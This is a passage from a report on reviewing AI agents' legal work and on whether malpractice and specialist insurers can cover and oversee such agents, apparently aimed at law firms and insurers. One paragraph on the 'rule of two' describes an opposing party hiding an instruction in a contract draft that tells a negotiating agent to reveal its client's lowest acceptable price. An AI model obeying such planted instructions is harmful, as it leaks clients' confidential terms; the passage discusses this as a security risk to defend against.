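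The best recent evidence on rushed legal review is an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled for the claimant without a defence from the debtor (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case on average, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Of the cases they let through, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment (such as a debt that was too old to sue over), 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment. The law students who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case, and three of them reviewed each one.

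The court's attorneys were checking papers from debt buyers, not AI output, so the audit can't show how well lawyers supervise agents. But their conditions resemble those at a firm that relies on quick approvals. The reviewer sees many similar documents, has little time for each, and can't count on an opponent to point out mistakes, since only 6% of defendants in such cases respond.

Worledge and colleagues then tested whether AI could improve the review. They had 66 law students check cases with or without an AI assistant, which advised whether each case met each requirement and linked its advice to passages in the original papers. On average, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on each requirement. The assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search long documents, reducing errors by up to 62%.

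The links to the original papers were meant to limit automation bias. Earlier studies had found that people relied more on wrong recommendations when an AI explained itself in free text, and less when it gave them evidence they could check. The invented firm's agent could likewise show the client's standard term beside each proposed change. LAWPRO similarly asks for references to the paragraphs that mention the insured lawyer in one of its sample Copilot prompts for summarising a claim.

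This is encouraging evidence for using AI as a second reviewer, at least on tasks with a fixed list of requirements. Reviewing an agent's draft of a negotiated contract is harder because the lawyer must also judge whether the terms suit the client. The students also had more time than the court's staff.

### When agents produce more than lawyers can read

Full review can use up most of the time that AI saves. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox". If a lawyer needs an hour to draft a contract herself and 50 minutes to check the agent's version properly, the firm saves only ten minutes and is strongly tempted to shorten the check.

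Suppose the firm's agent drafts 1,000 emails a week, 20 of which contain an error. One lawyer has 30 hours to review them. She can read 300 carefully, at six minutes each, and catch 80% of the errors in them. If she reads all 1,000, she has less than two minutes for each and catches perhaps 30%. The table compares her options, assuming that she can pick out 300 riskier emails containing 15 of the 20 errors and that an automated check would find half of all errors.

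| How the firm reviews | Emails sent | Emails sent with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all of them quickly | 1,000 | 14 |
| Reads a random 300 carefully | 1,000 | About 15 |
| Reads the riskiest 300 carefully | 1,000 | 8 |
| Runs an automated check, then reads the riskiest 300 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Sends only a random 300 that she has read | 300 | About 1 |

The last option is the safest, but it leaves 700 emails waiting, and some may have deadlines. Sorting by risk looks like the best compromise if the firm can tell which emails are risky. The firm could send her any email that accepts a change to a contract, departs from the client's standard terms or concerns a large sum, and let the agent confirm meeting times without her. Oregon's OSB Professional Liability Fund similarly suggests a second, supervisory review for high-stakes or client-facing documents. A second reviewer who also caught 80%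 of the errors she saw would cut 4 errors in 1,000 to fewer than one, but only if she didn't tend to miss the same things as the first. She might also check less carefully because a colleague had already approved the work.

Random sampling helps a firm measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but it does little to protect the clients whose emails nobody reads. If the lawyer reads 300 random emails and finds no errors, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% contain an error she would notice. Williams objects that statistical methods don't suit drafted documents. In litigation, lawyers can use sampling to test software that sorts a fixed set of files, but each new draft is a separate piece of writing. That is a good reason not to judge one merger agreement by the quality of the last ten. It matters less for 1,000 similar emails about supply contracts, where the firm mainly wants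 to know whether the agent has got worse since last month.

Automated checks can cover every document, which no lawyer at the firm has time to do. The simplest checks follow fixed rules. For example, a program could compare each contract with a list of required clauses and block any email whose attachment has no clause on late deliveries. It would miss a clause that was present but badly worded, so the firm could use a second AI system to look for those. If both systems run on the same model, the second may well approve the first one's mistakes, so the firm should use a different model and test whether it finds planted errors.

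## Can an AI agent that works without a lawyer's review be insured?

An insurer could probably cover an agent that does narrow, repetitive legal work without review, if the policy expressly includes that work and the profession's rules allow it. No insurer seems to have publicly agreed to do this for a law firm. Crosby, an American firm, said in July 2026 that it was looking for such cover but doesn't seem to have announced a policy since.

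### Crosby's plan

Crosby is an AI-native law firm in New York whose agents and lawyers review and negotiate commercial contracts. It started in 2024 and has raised $86 million, according to CodeX TechIndex's *Crosby*.

Crosby's chief executive, Ryan Daniels, says in Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered* that the company charges once for each deal, however many drafts the two sides exchange. Every week the whole company looks at how many minutes its lawyers spend on similar tasks and tries to reduce the number. Daniels admits that this went too far at one point, when lawyers began to feel that they were working for the agents. Crosby then changed its software so that lawyers ask for the next contract when they are ready.

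In July, Daniels announced that Crosby was taking out professional liability insurance for its agents "so that they can do autonomous legal work". Crosby's lawyers still reviewed everything at the time, but he said the agents had improved so much that this would become unnecessary. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby to Insure Its Agents for Legal Liability*, Crosby planned to spend the next few months working with auditors on tests for the agents and talking to bar associations, state regulators and insurers. The article did not name an insurer.

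Insuring an agent doesn't seem to amount to treating it as an associate of the firm, though Artificial Lawyer argues that it implicitly does. A company can insure a delivery van without treating it as a driver, and an insurer can't give an agent a lawyer's status by agreeing to pay for its mistakes.

Jake Sendar, who founded a company that builds AI for autonomous legal transactions, objected that Crosby would end up selling software with insurance. He had thought AI-native firms appealed to clients because they combined AI's efficiency with the judgement and accountability of experienced professionals. Goodman writes in *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* that unsupervised output would not meet the professional and regulatory requirements for legal advice.

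Sendar is right that the client would lose a lawyer's judgement, but the client might keep more of the accountability than he suggests. Software vendors usually cap their liability, whereas the ABA's model rules stop a law firm from limiting its malpractice liability in advance unless the client has its own independent lawyer. A company that lost $600,000 because of a bad clause would much rather claim against an insured law firm than against a vendor whose liability is capped at one year's fees. Many of Crosby's clients probably have in-house lawyers, though, so Crosby could ask them to accept a cap.

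An underwriter might worry more about how Crosby charges. Daniels says a single price per deal gives the firm a reason to get the contract signed in as few rounds as possible, which is what clients want. But the quickest way to finish a negotiation is to give in, so if nobody reviews the drafts, the underwriter would want to know whether the agents concede more than Crosby's lawyers used to.

Crosby's plan is unusual even among AI-native firms, where a lawyer usually reviews and signs off the work after AI completes it. Goodman describes a directory of 58 AI-native firms, 59% of them in the United States and 16% in the United Kingdom.

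### Who would the policy insure?

According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. A client can't sue an agent, and an agent has no money to protect. Insurance for Crosby's agents would therefore have to cover Crosby against claims over what the agents do.

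That is easy to draft. An insurer could add a sentence like this to an ordinary malpractice policy:

> An error by an AI system that the firm uses to provide legal services counts as an error by the firm, whether or not a lawyer reviewed the work.

With this wording, the hypothetical 20-lawyer firm whose agent sends unreviewed emails would not have to argue that the agent's mistake was the firm's own failure to supervise. The last few words would also prevent the insurer from denying a claim because nobody had checked the email.

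The client would still have to prove negligence. If an agent leaves out a clause that a competent lawyer would have included, the client can argue that the work was substandard, whoever did it, and that sending the contract without review was itself negligent. The second argument should work well as long as insurers and state bars tell lawyers to review AI output. An insurer of unreviewed agents should probably expect to pay a larger share of its claims than LAWPRO does.

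Crosby has a further problem because it develops its own system. According to *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026), developers tend to face claims over defective design and poor performance, while users face claims over how they deployed and supervised a system. Crosby could face both kinds over the same contract, so it might need technology cover as well as malpractice cover. Its insurer would also have no outside vendor to pursue after paying a claim, except perhaps the company behind the underlying model.

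### Is unreviewed output a lawyer's service?

An insurer has a weak argument that a brief was not a legal service when a lawyer simply forgot to check it. The argument would be stronger against Crosby, because no lawyer would be meant to check the work.

Coverage probably depends more on what the firm sold the client than on whether anyone checked the work. If a company hires Crosby to negotiate a contract and Crosby accepts the job as its lawyer, the work is part of a legal service even if an agent does all of it. If the company pays for access to a platform and uses the agent's answers as given, an insurer could reasonably argue that the company bought software. Artificial Lawyer presents both arrangements as hypothetical. A firm that wants malpractice cover for its agents would benefit from specifying the first arrangement in its engagement letters.

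The dispute matters much less if the insurer knows what the agent does before it offers cover. Crosby has announced its plan publicly, so an insurer that insured Crosby with the clause above could hardly complain later that nobody had reviewed the work.

### Would it be unauthorised practice?

American states generally forbid practising law without a licence. A software company that sold legal advice from an agent directly to the public could break that rule. A law firm is in a better position, since its lawyers are licensed and take responsibility for the work. They still have to supervise the help they use, whether from a paralegal or from software.

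Crosby's main obstacle is that tests and spot checks may not count as supervision. California's guidance calls for a lawyer's review of an agent's legal advice, so Goodman's objection seems right in that state. Oregon's opinion only recommends a lawyer's approval. Crosby may find a state that accepts a well-tested agent whose work lawyers spot-check, which is presumably why it wants to talk to regulators as well as insurers.

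If a regulator ordered Crosby to stop, a typical malpractice policy would not replace its lost business or refund its clients' fees. Some policies exclude unauthorised practice altogether, so Crosby would need its insurer to remove or narrow that exclusion.

In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the leading English dispute over work by unauthorised people, the High Court held in September 2025 that an employee without authorisation may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, took the issue to the Court of Appeal and argued that proper supervision should be enough. The case concerned people, but letting an agent run a lawsuit without review would be hard to justify on either view, because no authorised person would be conducting the case or supervising the agent.

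*Mazur* matters less for negotiating contracts. English law reserves only a few activities, including conducting litigation, for authorised people, and negotiating a supply contract is not one of them. A law firm that let an agent negotiate would still have to meet the SRA's standards on competence and supervision.

The SRA approved a firm built around AI in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Every English firm must buy malpractice cover, so an insurer presumably accepted that firm too. This doesn't show that the insurer would cover work that nobody reviews.

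### What specialist insurers sell

A few companies sell insurance written specifically for AI. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) of San Francisco, which certifies and insures agents. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Fortune, 2025). Testudo, the agency that counts AI sanctions against lawyers, also sells AI insurance.

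Many of these products have no public policy wording. Zhu notes that for several important ones, the only descriptions are in press releases or market summaries. The table shows the main differences between products a law firm might consider.

| Product | Main customers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Businesses with AI agents | Losses from agents, sold alongside certification |
| Corgi | AI companies | Separate modules, each with its own limit and retention |
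| Armilla | Businesses that depend on AI systems | Damage from AI errors, hallucinations or poor performance, with no need for a hack |
| CFC | Technology companies and professionals | AI losses, through wording added to existing policies |
| Counterpart | Small businesses and professionals who use AI | Errors by their own AI tools or another company's |
| aiSure, from Mosaic and Munich Re | Businesses with measurable AI models | A payment when performance falls below an agreed level |
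| Orbital | Users of its residential property checks | Mistakes by Orbital's AI in a property purchase |

Corgi's AI liability insurance covers customers only for the modules they select. The modules listed in Artificial Lawyer's *Corgi Launches AI Liability Insurance* (2026) include hallucination and defamation, biased algorithms and data poisoning. None is for bad legal advice, and the only one with "autonomous" in its name is for bodily injury. Corgi describes the product as professional liability insurance for AI companies, so it might suit Harvey, which sells legal AI to law firms, better than a firm that uses Harvey.

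CFC and Counterpart come closer to what a law firm needs. CFC is adding AI wording to professional liability policies as well as cyber ones, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Counterpart covers professionals for errors by AI tools. FF News gives consultants, insurance agents and financial advisers as examples of those professionals but doesn't mention lawyers.

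Under the aiSure approach, a firm and its insurer might agree that a contracts agent should find at least 97% of missing clauses in a monthly test, and the insurer would pay if the score fell below that. The firm could then receive money even if no client lost anything. It could also receive nothing in a month when the agent passed the test but missed a clause that cost a client $600,000. Insurers call this mismatch between payouts and losses basis risk.

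Orbital's guarantee is probably the best model for a first policy on unreviewed legal work. It covers one kind of mistake in one kind of transaction, so the insurer can estimate the cost. Crosby's work is harder to insure this way because commercial contracts vary so much in value and content.

The largest limits for standalone AI policies are about $50 million, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC-led report. The report describes these policies as expensive, often narrow and in short supply.

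A firm should read the exclusions in these policies carefully. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying AI model, including hallucinations, because one faulty model could lead to claims against many customers at once. That makes sense for the insurer, but a legal agent is mostly an AI model with access to a firm's files and email. If it invented a term in a contract, the insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a mistake in setting up the agent. With that exclusion, an AI policy could be worth less to a law firm than a malpractice policy that doesn't mention AI.

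### How much weight can AIUC's report bear?

The main claim in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Trout and colleagues take the figure from an Aon fact sheet. They give it as of March 2026, although their bibliography says they consulted the fact sheet in December 2025. The number covers all industries, not just law. It is also hard to see how anyone could measure it well, since the same report quotes a warning that portfolio managers at insurers don't know their AI exposure because they don't ask about it. Most agent risk probably is in silent cover, but 90% is best treated as an informed guess. (A separate figure in the report, also over 90%, is the share of business leaders who say they need insurance for generative AI.)

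The report describes a disaster that causes $100 billion in direct damage, after which insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, and the United States loses several trillion dollars of output over five years. This scenario has little to do with bad contracts, and Rosanes stresses that it is not a forecast. Trout and colleagues compare it with the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 11 and refer readers to two cyber disaster scenarios from 2014 and 2015.

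AIUC's estimate of the rate of AI incidents is useful to a malpractice insurer. AIUC calculated that between 2023 and 2025, incidents involving leading AI models roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the whole period. It cautions that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. It also argues that the worst incidents are getting more serious, and gives cases of unauthorised practice of law as an example. But one of its two sources for those cases is a news story about Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, which licensed lawyers filed.

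The author list includes Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic, Adrien Ecoffet of OpenAI, and people from Aon, the insurer QBE and several universities. According to the report, a listed author may have written, researched or only reviewed some sections and need not agree with all of it, so the list doesn't mean that Anthropic or OpenAI endorses the report. AIUC has a commercial interest in the conclusion that businesses need AI insurance and common standards. According to a footnote, three authors work for AIUC, though four give it as their affiliation.

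Zhu, an engineer at New York University, agrees with much of the report, including that insurers should replace silent cover with express wording and that there is no mature data on losses from agents. But he doubts that one broad AI policy will dominate. He expects cyber, professional, product and performance insurance to share the risk, with rules for dividing a loss that has several causes. He generally puts wrong outputs and careless deployment under technology or professional liability. For most law firms, this suggests adding wording to the malpractice policy, which would also be simpler than buying a separate policy and arguing about which one applies.

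### What a test can tell an insurer

An insurer with no claims data on legal agents could test them instead. Trout and colleagues suggest multiplying the cost of an incident by the agent's failure rate and how much the firm uses it. The insurer would then adjust the price for the system's design, the industry and the chance of many claims at once. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) also propose underwriting agents individually, using traces of what they do.

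Zhu thinks the most important questions are what the agent may do and who has to approve it. A supervised agent and an unsupervised one can present very different risks even when they run on the same model. Many organisations might struggle to answer these questions. Goodman cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

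Trout and colleagues describe a security test called the "rule of two". An agent should be able to do at most two of these three things: read material from untrusted sources, see confidential data, and send messages outside or make important changes inside the organisation. An agent that negotiates contracts alone has to do all three, because it reads the other side's drafts, knows its client's terms and sends replies. The other side could hide an instruction in a draft telling the agent to reveal the lowest price its client would accept. If a lawyer approves each email, the agent cannot send such a reply on its own.

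AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents in businesses. To earn a certificate, a company must use particular safeguards and reach set scores in tests that it repeats every quarter. The safeguards against hallucinations include filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and citations that users can follow. According to AIUC's report, AIUC-1 is more demanding on this point than ISO 42001, the main international standard for managing AI systems, which doesn't mention hallucinations.

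In the summer of 2026, Harvey became the first legal AI company to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Goodman. The certificate is useful evidence that Harvey's agents met a general standard for business software. It doesn't cover the law firms that use them, so an insurer can't use it to determine whether a particular firm has switched off its lawyers' review. AIUC-1 also doesn't test legal competence, and an agent could be secure and still choose the wrong governing law. Harvey and its competitor Legora have published benchmarks of legal work, but each company designed its own.

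An insurer can't get a claims rate from even a good legal test, because most errors never lead to a claim. The table applies this to an agent that handles 1,000 contracts a year without review. It assumes that half of the errors that cost a client money lead to a claim the insurer has to pay, and that the average payment is $200,000.

| Serious errors per 1,000 contracts | Yearly claims cost if 1 error in 100 costs a client money | Yearly claims cost if 1 error in 10 does |
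|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

A test on 200 old contracts that found four errors would fit any of the three rows. The insurer's best estimate for a firm that now pays $120,000 for its whole malpractice policy could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10 or more in either direction. Malpractice insurers have one advantage over AIUC, which is that decades of claims show them what a missing clause costs, whoever left it out. They mainly need to learn how often agents make such mistakes and how often those mistakes hurt clients.

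Crosby could help with the first part, because its lawyers still review everything and it records their decisions. Its agents could mark the drafts they would have sent without review, while lawyers kept checking them. If the lawyers found no serious errors in 3,000 marked drafts of one kind of contract, perhaps simple confidentiality agreements, the true rate of serious errors that lawyers can spot would probably be below one in 1,000. An insurer might then cover that kind of contract up to a low limit. Once the lawyers stopped reviewing every draft, Crosby would have to keep checking a random sample and repeat the trial whenever it changed the model.

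## Does insurance act as oversight of AI agents, and what incentives does it create?

Malpractice insurers oversee law firms' use of AI agents only weakly. They give advice and ask a few questions, but they rarely check the answers, and no insurer seems to have published a price or condition that depends on how well a firm supervises an agent. Some mutual insurers owned by large firms have shown that closer oversight is possible, but even they have little financial reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim, such as wasting a judge's time with invented cases.

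### The theory and its critics

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can sometimes do more than the government to make people take care, because insurers are better at collecting the information that safety standards depend on. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, they add that an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk, while government regulators are not paid for performance.

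*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) lists seven ways insurers can influence their customers. They can charge riskier customers more, refuse to cover some of them, write terms that leave part of the loss with the customer, manage claims, give safety advice, pay for research, and work with public regulators. An insurer could use most of these on the invented 20-lawyer firm whose agent emails people without a lawyer's approval. For instance, it could charge the firm more until the partners turn the approval setting back on, or decline to renew the policy.

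Critics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers achieve this very often. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises their examples, which include insurers that underprice risk to win customers, fail to coordinate with each other, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide information. A retention makes an insured firm more careful than full cover would, but the firm may still be less careful than it would be without insurance. Insurance reduces harm overall only if it has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect", meaning that the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates.

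Such an effect is more likely when people already had too little reason to take care. Suppose a sole practitioner with $50,000 in assets makes a mistake that costs a client $600,000. Without insurance she can lose only $50,000, so she has less reason to be careful than a rich firm. An insurer that covers the whole loss has a much stronger reason to make her careful. Trout also mentions overconfidence, which seems a real danger for a lawyer whose agent has been right a hundred times in a row.

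But Trout sees much less room for insurers to help with small losses and with accidents caused by a company's products, because the market already gives sellers a reason to take care. Legal work resembles a product in this respect. The client who buys it usually bears the loss and can hire another firm next time. (Trout works for AIUC, the company that certifies and insures agents, though AIUC did not fund the research.)

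### The record in other kinds of insurance

Fire and car insurance are the usual examples of insurers successfully improving safety. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments still turn its model codes into law. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design for decades. In both cases, insurers worked together, and an inspection or test could show whether a building or car was safe enough.

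Directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders against shareholder lawsuits, among other things, has a worse record. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith argued in a 2010 book that it undermines those lawsuits and, in its form at the time, imposed costs on public companies by weakening a check on their managers. Baker and Swedloff describe an insurer in this market that prices each company individually but gives it minimal help preventing losses. An insurer can therefore study a customer closely enough to set a price without doing much to change the customer's behavior.

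In the extreme case, gun violence, insurers do almost nothing about the problem because liability policies exclude most of the claims that might have given them a reason to act. A malpractice insurer that excluded AI errors would likewise lose its main financial reason to help lawyers avoid them.

Most writers on AI compare AI insurance with cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s. Cyber insurers do now commonly ask applicants about authentication, backups and incident response plans, according to Above the Law, which says AI governance "may be next".

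CSIS gives two different accounts of the history of cyber insurance. In one passage, it says underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. In another, it says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told it. Both may be partly right, because some precautions are much easier to verify than others. An insurer could ask to see whether multi-factor authentication is on, or whether an agent is allowed to send email without approval. How carefully a lawyer reads the agent's drafts is harder to check, so insurers will probably have more success limiting what agents may do than improving how well lawyers supervise them.

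### Plans to govern AI through insurance

In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch are optimistic about insurance as oversight. They propose lower premiums for AI systems that firms test and monitor well, and premiums so high for unaudited systems that some would become uninsurable. They also suggest premiums that rise with each decision an AI system makes, which for law firms would be another alternative to pricing by headcount.

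Some specialist insurers already inspect the AI they insure. Armilla tests a customer's models for weaknesses before it offers cover, and it refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnostics, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*. Malpractice insurers would find this harder because they would have to assess a law firm's lawyers as well as its software, and a premium of $120,000 doesn't pay for much testing.

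Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. An employee of AIUC, which sells outside checks on AI, replied to them in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The employee concedes that such checks could turn into box-ticking and that insurers might shield customers from liability without making anyone safer.

Trout goes furthest, proposing that a few leading AI developers be required to insure catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Law firms already have something like such a mutual, although the proposal isn't aimed at them.

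CSIS argues that insurance has already become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, and that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI instead of setting standards and covering the firms that meet them. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, although Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that some haven't put them into use. So far, CSIS's argument doesn't fit law firms well, because most malpractice policies still don't seem to mention AI, and in most states a firm that lost its cover could keep practicing without it.

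### What lawyers' own insurers have done

Baker and Swedloff also wrote the most detailed study of how malpractice insurers try to prevent losses (Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, 2017). They interviewed 53 people, including brokers, underwriters and the general counsels of law firms, mostly in 2013 and 2014. They found many of the interviewees through referrals, so the sample isn't random. They concentrated on the mutual insurers, which then covered roughly 40% of American lawyers in firms with more than 50 lawyers.

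None of the interviewees in Swedloff's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* (Temple 10-Q, 2016) suggested that insurance makes lawyers careless. Swedloff gives several reasons. The trade press reports malpractice suits, which can drive away clients. Partners have their own money in the firm, and they hate to learn that it has more claims than its rivals. Insurance can't remove these concerns, so large firms ask their insurers how to avoid claims. Insurers and brokers also use this advice as marketing.

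Some mutual insurers do more than advise their members. MPC, which San Francisco firms founded in the early 1980s, audits its members every year. According to one broker-side account, the auditors can pick someone at random and ask whether she has read the firm's manual. They could now also ask her to show them the settings of the firm's AI agent. A commercial insurance executive told Baker and Swedloff that no firm would answer an ordinary underwriter's questions as openly as MPC's members answer each other's.

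In their earlier article, Baker and Swedloff warn that lawyers guard their independence, argue skilfully around rules, and may let partners who bring in a lot of business ignore them. Lawyers seem more willing to accept an insurer's demands when their firms own the insurer. A general counsel at a mutual's member firm said of the mutual's demands, "we own it, and we direct it to do so."

The study can't show that audits reduce claims. The same executive said MPC had "unbelievably good results" and that its members credited peer review, but a firm that accepts annual audits was probably more careful than average before it joined. The study also contains little about small firms. Their premiums are too low to pay for individual attention, so Baker and Swedloff expect insurers to take a "cookie cutter" approach to them. Most of the firms in the court decisions about invented citations are solo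 or small practices, so insurers probably give the closest oversight to firms that are less likely to appear in those decisions.

### When does review pay for itself?

An invented example shows how much an insurer might have to offer. A high-volume firm's agent reviews 10,000 contracts a year, and its mistakes lead to five claims of $60,000 each. Having lawyers check the agent's work would cost the firm $200,000 a year and prevent four of the five claims. The firm's retention is $10,000 per claim.

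| Yearly cost | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' review | $0 | $200,000 |
| Firm's share of claims | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurer's share of claims | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $260,000 |

Review costs $200,000 and prevents $240,000 in claims, a net saving of $40,000, so a firm without insurance would choose it. An insured firm would spend the same $200,000 but save only $40,000 in claims, because the rest of the benefit goes to the insurer. If the firm considers only these costs, it will pay for review only if its premium falls by more than $160,000.

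The insurer can afford that because it saves $200,000 on claims. Any discount between $160,000 and $200,000 leaves both of them better off. But the insurer needs to verify that lawyers are doing the review. If an audit costs more than $40,000 a year, it uses up the entire gain, and no discount can satisfy both sides.

An ordinary discount would be too small to cover the cost of review. If the firm's premium is $350,000 and the insurer's rules allow a credit of up to 25%, the firm would save at most $87,500 on its premium. With the $40,000 it saves on retentions, the total would be $127,500, still well below the cost of review.

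The insurer could instead raise the retention. If it were above $50,000, avoiding four claims would save the firm more than $200,000, so review would pay for itself without a discount. The firm would then have very little insurance against claims of this size, but would still be covered for much larger ones. A small firm might be unable to pay five such retentions in a bad year.

The firm may also have its own reasons to choose review. If each claim costs it more than $40,000 in lost clients, partners' time and higher premiums later, four fewer claims are worth more than $200,000 to it, even with the $10,000 retention. Losses that large seem likely for a firm with a valuable reputation, which fits what Baker and Swedloff heard, but less likely for a firm that sells cheap contracts to one-time customers. Delay also weakens the incentive, because the firm pays for review now, while the claims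 may arrive after the partner who cut the review budget has retired.

### Do law firms' insurers meet the conditions for oversight?

Insurance can work as oversight only if the insurer sees how carefully a firm uses its agents, knows which precautions reduce losses, rewards those precautions in its price or terms, and avoids losing the firm to a less strict rival. Most malpractice insurers don't fully meet any of these conditions.

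Insurers currently see very little of how law firms use and supervise AI agents. CSIS says insurers can't tell which models their customers run or whether the controls they describe exist, and the few AI questions on malpractice applications don't change that. Agents could make supervision easier to observe. Firms often have no record of how long a partner spent checking a paralegal's letter, but an agent's software can record when a lawyer opened a draft and when she approved it. A firm could share those times with its insurer without sharing the client's documents. The insurer could then identify the hastiest approvals, although a draft left open during lunch would look like a long review.

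Insurers know that some precautions help, such as looking up every citation and not letting an agent move money alone, but they don't know how much review is enough, because nobody seems to have measured how many AI errors practising lawyers catch. Zhu points out that cyber insurance developed before insurers had much claims history, partly by working through scenarios. His emphasis on an agent's autonomy is a sensible place to start, since an underwriter can tell without claims data that an agent with access to the client account is riskier than one that only drafts. But the underwriter would still have to guess whether to cut the safer firm's premium by 5% or 50%.

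Rewards are even less developed, as the lack of published AI discounts suggests. ALAS charges every member the same price per lawyer for a given retention and limit, so a careful firm gets no discount. ALAS relies instead on choosing its members. Baker and Swedloff found in its 2011 annual report that it had declined to renew 20 firms since 1992, about one a year from a membership in the hundreds. Even rare refusals could frighten other members, because a firm would struggle to explain to its next insurer why its own mutual had dropped it. But the threat of non-renewal is a crude way to persuade a decent firm to check its agents a bit more carefully.

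Competition is the hardest obstacle to overseeing AI agents through insurance while insurers have so much capacity to sell. An insurer that demands proof that a firm reviews its agents' work can lose that firm to one that only asks it to tick a box. In 2014, a commercial insurance executive estimated that firms with clean records were paying 30 to 35 points less in the commercial market than ALAS charged. ALAS members mostly stayed anyway, because they valued stability and good advice. ALAS has gained 38 members since 2020, and the broker Aon built its own loss prevention unit to compete with it. Insurers may therefore win customers by giving useful help, even though imposing conditions may lose them some.

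A compulsory insurer with no rivals, such as Ontario's LAWPRO, avoids that problem. But LAWPRO has to cover every lawyer, and it doesn't base its charges on AI use.

### How firms might respond

Discounts for written review policies would mostly encourage firms to write policies rather than check contracts. Suppose the high-volume firm could get a $170,000 discount by showing its insurer a policy that cost $10,000 to prepare. The firm would gain $160,000 without checking a single contract, while the insurer would collect $170,000 less and still pay $250,000 in claims. The insurer would do better to base the discount on how many planted errors the firm's lawyers found, as long as somebody removed the ones they missed before the contracts went out.

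Higher prices for risky agents would tempt firms to hide them. If an insurer charged the invented 20-lawyer firm 25% more because its agent sends unreviewed emails, disclosing this would add $30,000 a year to the firm's premium. The partners might prefer to leave the agent out of the application, or not ask their colleagues what they use. The threat of rescission discourages lies, but it also makes firms nervous about volunteering details that might later prove wrong.

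Insurers could encourage firms to report mistakes by promising not to raise a firm's premium for reporting one that harmed nobody. CSIS wants the government to run an AI incident database modelled on the US aviation safety reporting system, which lets pilots report problems in confidence. Bar-related insurers, which badly need this kind of information, could run a smaller version for lawyers. They would first have to settle whether a client who later sued could obtain the reports.

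An insurer might also push firms to ban useful tools, because it pays for an agent's mistakes but doesn't benefit from the time the agent saves. If an agent saves a firm $300,000 a year in lawyers' time but adds $50,000 in claims, an insurer that can't adjust the premium would prefer that the firm not use it. An insurer that can charge for the extra claims has no such reason to object, and the firm still saves far more than it pays. Charging for the risk is usually better than a ban, particularly because some lawyers would ignore the ban and use a chatbot on their phones.

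Detailed requirements would favour large firms. If it costs $40,000 a year to keep logs, test the agent and complete the insurer's forms, a firm of 1,000 lawyers pays $40 per lawyer, a firm of 20 pays $2,000 per lawyer, and a sole practitioner pays the full $40,000. A large firm would spend more than a sole practitioner, but probably not 1,000 times more. Sole practitioners would either give up agents or use them without telling anyone. An insurer of small firms could reduce this problem by asking for a few settings that any lawyer can switch on in an afternoon.

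Insurers could also help small firms by bargaining with vendors. A sole practitioner has little chance of changing a software company's standard contract. An insurer that covers thousands of lawyers could ask the company to require a lawyer's approval by default, keep its logs for longer than 90 days and accept more liability. The added liability would directly benefit the insurer, which could recover more from the vendor after paying a claim. There seems to be no public example of a malpractice insurer negotiating such terms. If insurers steered every firm to one approved product, all the firms would be exposed to the same fault.

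### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

A lawyer could one day be negligent for not using AI. The ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI accepts that lawyers may eventually have to use it to do some tasks competently. American courts have also held people liable for ignoring a useful technology before it was standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court rejected the defense that most other tugs had none either.

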